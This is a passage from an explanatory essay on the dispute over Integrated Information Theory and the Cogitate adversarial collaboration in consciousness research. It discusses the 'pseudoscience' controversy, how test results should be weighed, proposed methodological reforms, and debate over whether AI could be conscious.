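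The two sides work from conflicting paradigms, which explains why each finds the other exasperating, but this conflict is less convincing as an answer to the objections. People who aren't functionalists can also see that Φ is undefined for brains. Seth, for example, co-wrote that objection and doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. A theory that starts from experience also still has to show that its formulas follow from its axioms.

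### Does the label fit?

Several people who think IIT has serious problems still objected to the word "pseudoscience". Chalmers wrote on X that using it was "like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute", and called it disproportionate and "unsupported by good reasoning" (post reproduced in Down To Earth, *Nobody knows how consciousness works*, 2023). Lau, who was working in Japan, found the comparison insensitive and thought it disproportionate to liken an academic opinion to mass killing. Seth told Nature that the label was "inflammatory". He and Alex Gomez-Marin later assessed the charge at more length in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (2025), where they hoped to draw positive lessons from the clash for a field that became respectable only three decades ago.

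Erik Hoel defended IIT in The Intrinsic Perspective as an ambitious theory rather than misinformation, and remarked that the letter had at least ten times as many signatures as citations. He has criticised IIT, but he is not neutral, since he is Tononi's former student and later co-wrote the 2025 reply. In *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory*, Ruan and Li (2024) argue that the groundwork of IIT is more about autonomous systems, or systems that have reached some other critical complexity. They think the theory's difficulties arise from the gap between this groundwork and its claims about consciousness, and are "far from being 'pseudoscience'".

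The 2025 commentary defines pseudoscience as untestable claims that people present as science. IIT's proponents present it as science, and no one can now describe a test of its claim that every conscious experience, in any system, is identical to a structure of causes and effects. Taken literally, the definition makes part of IIT pseudoscience.

If being hard to test makes IIT pseudoscience, the same is true of the claim that a perfect computer simulation of a brain would be conscious, which many respected scientists hold. That definition is too broad, because "pseudoscience" gets its force from suggesting something close to a sham. IIT's proponents did what astrologers usually don't: they put predictions on record before seeing the Cogitate data, and their prediction of sustained synchrony publicly failed. The signatories would answer that this prediction doesn't follow from the core of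 the theory, and if they are right, the core is harder to refute than it looks. "Unfinished and oversold" would still describe IIT better than "pseudoscience" and would have been easier to defend.

### The same quarrel about AI

Seth and Tononi, who had both defended IIT against the pseudoscience label, wrote about AI in Nature in October 2026 with Ned Block, the philosopher who had questioned whether GNWT explains experience. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) conclude that silicon-based AI is "unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is. They argue that intelligence and consciousness are different things, that computational functionalism is doubtful, and that on several theories consciousness depends on what a system is made of. They also worry that concern for AI will draw attention away from people and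 animals.

Fleming (2026), who had helped to draft the 2023 letter, replied on 1 December in *Unconscious by default?* with a familiar complaint. He argues that Seth, Block and Tononi settle the question before anyone does an experiment, because they define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that any ability a scientist could measure in a machine counts as intelligence and so cannot count as evidence of consciousness. Fleming points out that research on human consciousness has advanced by comparing conscious with unconscious processing, and has linked consciousness to functions such as monitoring one's own thoughts. Scientists can look for those functions in machines too. He suspects that the idea of consciousness without any function may be abandoned like *élan vital*, the spark that some 19th-century thinkers believed living things must have.

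Fleming agrees that fluent language can fool people into seeing a mind where there is none. His objection is strongest against the distinction between intelligence and consciousness, and he says much less about the other two arguments. He replies that if consciousness depends on biology, planning or imagination might too, and engineers might one day reproduce the relevant biology in silicon. Seth leaves some room for this in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where he thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

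## What did the episode show about the limits of adversarial collaboration?

The signatories of the 2023 letter complained that Cogitate had tested side predictions of IIT rather than IIT itself. The Cogitate researchers largely accept that description, which also applies to the experiment's test of GNWT.

### Testing the biology and keeping the core

Ferrante and colleagues separate each theory's core claims from its biological predictions. IIT's core is integrated information and GNWT's is the global workspace, while the biological predictions are about where and when these appear in the brain. The core claims are hard to test directly, so Cogitate tested the biological predictions. Its members acknowledge that a theorist can respond to a failed prediction by changing the predictions and keeping the core.

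*(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (Negro, 2024) shows that several steps separate IIT's core claims from its predictions. The core consists of the axioms and the claim that consciousness is integrated information. A particular formula for Φ adds mathematical assumptions, and Tononi has changed the formula several times while keeping the core. The prediction that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness adds anatomical assumptions about where neurons form grids. If that prediction fails, the mistake could be in the core, the formula or the anatomical assumptions. GNWT's step from broadcasting to the prefrontal cortex similarly depends on where neurons with long connections are densest.

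The same is true outside consciousness research. Imre Lakatos, whose philosophy of science Cogitate adopted, thought scientists could protect a theory's core by revising the assumptions around it, provided that the revised theory made new predictions and some of them came true. Otherwise the research programme was "degenerating", though even then only a better programme could replace it. To show why new predictions matter, Negro borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's comparison between an archer who hits the bullseye and one who hits a blank wall and draws a bullseye around the arrow.

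How much a failure should hurt the core depends on how strongly the core implied the prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 30% confident in a theory's core. They think the predicted result has a 50% chance of turning up even if the core is false, perhaps because rival theories predict it too. If the core makes the result 95% likely, Bayes' rule gives their confidence after a failure as

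(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 4%

If the core makes the result only 60% likely, it is

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 26%

A success would raise the same person's confidence to about 45% if the link were close, but only to about 34% if it were loose. So a theorist who says after a failure that the prediction was only loosely tied to the theory's core should also have expected a success to add little support.

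Nobody agreed on such numbers for Cogitate, and even informal judgements differ. Negro wrote in 2024 that all three of its predictions were quite peripheral. Two years later he and his colleagues mapped IIT as a network of claims, and the prediction of sustained synchrony was the most central claim about the brain. Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, points out that both judgements can be right, since a prediction can be central among the biological claims and still rely on many extra assumptions. The failure of synchrony is probably closer to the 26% case than the 4% case, so it counts against IIT's core, but only modestly.

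Tim Bayne defended IIT more broadly in the article that Medical Xpress reprinted. He argued that the core of *any* theory of consciousness is very hard to test, because researchers have to assume disputed principles to connect it with data. That is a good reply to anyone who singles out IIT. It also means that Cogitate would have had the same problem with a different pair of theories.

### Why counting passes misleads

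Cogitate's members had no agreed formula for combining results. They gave some predictions and recording methods more weight than others, but had not decided how many successes on minor predictions would make up for a failure on a major one, or what to conclude when electrodes and MEG gave conflicting results.

They also call their approach "lenient", because a theory could avoid failure by succeeding on just one feature of a picture, as IIT did on duration. A theory with several chances is more likely to pass by luck. If three independent features each had a 20% chance of showing the right pattern for some unrelated reason, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

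Under a rule that required every feature, IIT would have failed both of its critical predictions, because information about which way a face was turned faded too soon. GNWT failed on duration even under the more lenient rule actually used. IIT's apparent lead that evening in New York was therefore due in good part to a rule that few people in the audience can have known about.

Some leniency is reasonable, because a strict rule can fail a theory over one weak measurement, and experimenters would learn little from that. Ferrante and colleagues ask for a formal method that accounts for how central a prediction is, how large the measurement errors are and whether results agree across samples. In the meantime they invite readers to "weigh the evidence themselves". This is honest, but it leaves readers, who have their own prior loyalties, to do the job that the collaboration was supposed to make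 easier.

### "Their IQ leaps 15 points"

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the term "adversarial collaboration", advised Cogitate's three leaders. According to Quanta Magazine, he warned them that opponents don't change their minds. When opponents face an inconvenient result, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to accommodate it.

On stage in New York, Melanie Boly said the results supported IIT's claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness, without the prefrontal cortex or global broadcasting. Dehaene joked that he had decided to follow Kahneman's advice. He said the interesting question was whether pictures irrelevant to the task would cause ignition at the front of the brain, and that the answer was yes.

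The published paper includes separate commentaries from the two sides alongside the consortium's own discussion, so readers can see where they disagree. Chis-Ciure summarises both commentaries. Boly, Koch and Tononi accept that the data did not support sustained synchrony but deny that the data were good enough to count against it. They cite the shortage of electrodes in early visual areas and object that the consortium loosened its rule for including electrodes after registering it, which let in some that had shown no sustained activity. They also suggest that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies.

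The complaint about the rule is fair, and the consortium lists the change among its departures from the registered plan. But Ferrante and colleagues report that the stricter selection gave similar results. Moving to lower frequencies doesn't help much either, at least with these data, because the low-frequency synchrony they found was brief. The shortage of electrodes is still a better excuse than either of these.

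Dehaene counted the ignition at the start of each picture as confirming GNWT and blamed the failures on limited electrode coverage and coarse signals. He told Quanta Magazine that no ignition followed a picture's disappearance probably because the volunteers' minds had wandered, so that "consciousness became decoupled from the stimulus". But everyone had agreed beforehand to assume that people experienced each picture for as long as it was on screen. Even when a picture was relevant to the task, and minds should have wandered less, the prefrontal cortex held no detectable information about the picture's category when it disappeared. Dehaene's idea could still be tested by checking whether a second ignition appears when people are paying attention to the moment a picture vanishes.

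Dehaene has kept the theory. He presented ignition as a key prediction in a February lecture (Dehaene, 2026), and in June Dehaene and Naccache (2026) listed it first among the "well established" signatures of conscious access. Their description of ignition as what happens when a stimulus enters awareness is reasonably well supported, because Cogitate did find a prefrontal response at that point. But GNWT lacks an account of how the workspace registers that a stimulus has gone.

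Lau told Zimmer in 2025 that he had seen no sign that the challenges had affected either theory. Melloni had answered this kind of criticism in 2023 with Lakatos's argument. She told Quanta Magazine that people don't change their minds, but that how they respond to a challenge makes their theory "progress or degenerate", and that scientists eventually abandon a theory that degenerates. Anil Seth thinks the most we can hope for is that "other people may change their minds".

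It is reasonable to judge adversarial collaboration by its effect on bystanders, who have less to lose, but this would be more convincing if someone had measured that effect. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025) write in *Methodological issues in consciousness research* that nobody knows what evidence would change a given researcher's mind, and they suspect that the answer is arbitrary.

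### Two theories out of dozens

Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues conclude that adversarial collaborations, which take years and cost millions of dollars, can't test every theory of consciousness. Bayne and Seth listed 22 biological theories in 2022, and two years later the broadcaster Robert Kuhn, using looser criteria, counted more than 200, according to Monash Lens. Cogitate tested two. Planning began in 2018 and the main paper came out in 2025, but the results eliminated neither theory. Testing every pair of Bayne and Seth's 22 theories, one pair at a time, would take 231 collaborations.

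The Templeton World Charity Foundation set up five adversarial collaborations, as Gibbons and colleagues note, and the results of each can also bear on theories it wasn't designed to test. For example, some higher-order theories hold that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience. Cogitate didn't find the direction of a face represented there, which is a problem for these theories as well as for GNWT.

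The choice of theories was also less arbitrary than it looked from the audience. Lau attended the workshop in Seattle as a defender of higher-order theories. According to Quanta Magazine, the group never found predictions that would separate these theories from GNWT, so a different project took up higher-order theories, with Lau and Ned Block as the opponents. But adversarial collaboration also requires opponents to disagree about something an experiment can measure, and to be talking about the same thing. Olivia Carter, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, doubted that IIT and GNWT met the second condition, because she thought IIT was about the content of experience and GNWT was more about working memory and attention.

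The better defence of Cogitate is to compare it with earlier work in the field. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) cite the survey of 412 experiments, which found that only 15% challenged a theory and only 7% were designed to test more than one. Mudrik and Seth both have a stake in adversarial collaborations, but the figures are hard to dispute. Adversarial collaboration is slow, but it is still an improvement because it puts two theories at risk of failing, while most of the earlier experiments put none at risk.

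### Results on a stage

Megan Peters objected that the public and journalists heard Cogitate's findings in a theatre before independent researchers could review them. This made little difference to the paper's conclusion, which survived review largely unchanged. But it affected how people first heard about the results, because the theatre, the bet and the scoreboard all suggested that one side would win.

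Chalmers, who helped to organise the evening, wrote to Snaprud in 2024 that the organisers had hoped the 25-year bet would attract some attention, and had succeeded "perhaps a little too well". He thought the coverage was mostly good for the field, but that articles about winners and losers had helped set off the controversy. In hindsight, he thought it might have been better to release the results more quietly at first.

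Liad Mudrik, who had presented the project on stage, saw the 2023 letter's effects on her own students. A few weeks after it appeared, one of them defended a doctoral dissertation at Tel Aviv University before an examiner from outside the field. According to Mudrik, the examiner began by asking why they were discussing consciousness at all, since word had just spread that it was pseudoscience.

In June 2024 Mudrik sought out Lau at the field's annual conference in Tokyo, their first face-to-face meeting since the dispute began. Snaprud came across them talking. Mudrik told Lau that this way of speaking "affects many people". He said that he had thought about it and that it obviously had a downside, but young researchers should know what they were getting into. When Mudrik suggested that the field was moving in a problematic direction rather than doomed, he replied, "Well, the field is doomed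 in my opinion."

Lau then told Mudrik that he was leaving consciousness research. He didn't want to train more young people for it, and he had accepted a job running a brain-imaging laboratory in South Korea. Mudrik called this "a loss for all of us", but Lau said he didn't think so.

Adversarial collaboration is only partly to blame for this. The examiner was repeating a word from the letter, and Lau's complaints about funding and publicity went back a decade. Peters liked the method enough to help organise a similar series of debates in another field during the Covid lockdowns. Some of the opponents also kept working together. Mudrik wrote a joint paper on theories of consciousness with Boly, Dehaene, Seth and Stephen Fleming, who had helped to draft the letter (Mudrik 2025). The lesson about publicity is narrow and easy to follow. Researchers should have their results reviewed before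 they book a public event to present them.

### Stating the odds in advance

Intrepid, another Templeton collaboration, tests IIT against two versions of predictive processing, the view that the brain perceives by building a model of the world and correcting its errors. In 2023, two Intrepid members, Jakob Hohwy and Karl Friston, joined Andrew Corcoran in arguing for a Bayesian form of adversarial collaboration. Each side would state how probable each possible result was under its theory, and a precise prediction that came true would count for more because it was more likely to fail.

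*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Intrepid's experiments, which uses the blind spot, the place in each eye where the optic nerve leaves the retina. The part of the visual cortex that corresponds to one eye's blind spot gets no direct input from that eye. Volunteers judge the distance between dots on either side of the blind spot, the size of circles around it and the curve of a movement beside it. They make the same judgements elsewhere in the visual field and with the other eye.

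According to IIT, the structure of this part of the cortex determines how space feels. There is less cortex for the blind spot, so space there should seem smaller and the dots should look closer together. Friston's theory, active inference, predicts no such shift, only less consistent judgements. Cyriel Pennartz's theory, neurorepresentationalism, predicts either no shift or a modest one. The protocol records "medium" confidence for IIT's and Friston's predictions and "high" confidence for Pennartz's.

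This prediction improves on Cogitate's in one respect, because it follows from IIT's explanation of why experience is spatial and so is closer to the theory's core. It is also risky, since earlier studies had found little or no distortion across the blind spot. But "medium" can't be used in Bayes' rule because it isn't a number, and a modest shrinkage would fit both IIT and neurorepresentationalism. The protocol appeared in January 2026, although the team had expected results by the end of 2025.

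### How far a success reaches

Robert Chis-Ciure of the University of Sussex worries about a different problem, which he calls a ratchet. When a prediction succeeds, supporters claim the success for the whole theory, and when it fails, they blame the electrodes or the statistics. He cites Dehaene's commentary on Cogitate as an example. Dehaene noted that the experiment had not tested IIT's mathematical core, but he read the prefrontal ignition as confirming the core of his own theory.

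His remedy, published in November 2026, is the second version of the Measure Centrality Index. Before an experiment, researchers would list every possible outcome, which part of the theory each would count against, and what the theory's proponents have agreed to change if it occurs. A success could then support only the parts that a matching failure would have threatened. He calls this the Reach Principle, and part of the argument for it is simple probability. If a result E is more likely under a theory K than under its rival H, then the absence of E must be less likely under K:

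P(E | K) > P(E | H) implies P(not E | K) < P(not E | H)

A theory can gain support from one outcome only if it would lose support from another. Cogitate's registered plan defined what would count as a pass or a failure, but not which part of the theory each result would count for or against. On Chis-Ciure's reading, the failed synchrony prediction counts at most against IIT's proposal about the posterior cortex. But if the prediction had succeeded, nothing on record would have stopped supporters from claiming a victory for IIT as a whole.

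The index would make that kind of claim harder to make unchallenged. It would not have settled the argument over synchrony, which is about whether the data were good enough, a question Chis-Ciure leaves to other methods. Proponents could also nominally put their theory's core at risk while agreeing that a failure would count only very slightly against it. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues saw the first version of the index mainly as a guide to which measurements are worth making, and doubted that it would work when theorists use the same words for different things.

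### Arguing about the core

Where experiments can't reach a theory's core, opponents could collaborate on the arguments. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, offer a procedure with five steps:

1. The theory's advocate and its critic agree on its weak points and on what would answer the objections.
2. The critic builds the strongest version of the theory, under the advocate's supervision.
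3. The critic develops objections to that version, and the advocate checks that they don't rest on misunderstandings.
4. The advocate answers using only ideas the theory already contains. They repeat this and the previous step as often as they need to.
5. Either the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument has met an objection, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs revising.

If the advocate can answer everything with familiar arguments, there is nothing to publish. Kelvin McQueen and Markus Müller, working with a neutral mediator, tried the procedure on a proposal McQueen had developed with Chalmers. The proposal uses IIT to explain how consciousness might collapse quantum states. McQueen and Müller found that its equations needed a surprisingly large number of extra terms to make the rate of collapse depend on differences in what an experience is like.

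The procedure would suit some of the disputes over IIT, such as whether its axioms lead to its formulas. But it would have required the signatories to defend IIT in its best form before attacking it, and Tononi to say which objections would make him revise it. That is a lot to ask of people who have called each other's work pseudoscience and pseudo-consciousness. The procedure also can't eliminate a theory, because it succeeds only when the theory is defended or revised.

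### Are the theories worth testing?

All these repairs assume that large theories of consciousness deserve the effort. Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, who signed the 2023 letter and co-wrote the 2025 commentary with Klincewicz and colleagues, put the question in the title of a paper in Neuron in October 2026: *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?*

Sceptics can point out that after seven years Cogitate had eliminated neither theory, and that some of the successful predictions were ones many other theories share. Researchers could have mapped where the brain holds information about faces without mentioning Φ or a workspace. But probably no one would have searched hundreds of prefrontal electrodes for a second burst of activity at the moment a picture vanished if GNWT had not predicted one. The absence of that burst is among Cogitate's more informative findings.

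Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues considered several ways of studying consciousness without choosing between theories, and judged most of them promising but underdeveloped. They also noted that without a theory, it is hard to test whether an AI system is conscious. People can say what they are conscious of, but researchers can't rely on an AI system's claim to be conscious. To devise a test that detects consciousness itself, researchers would first have to know what produces it in humans.
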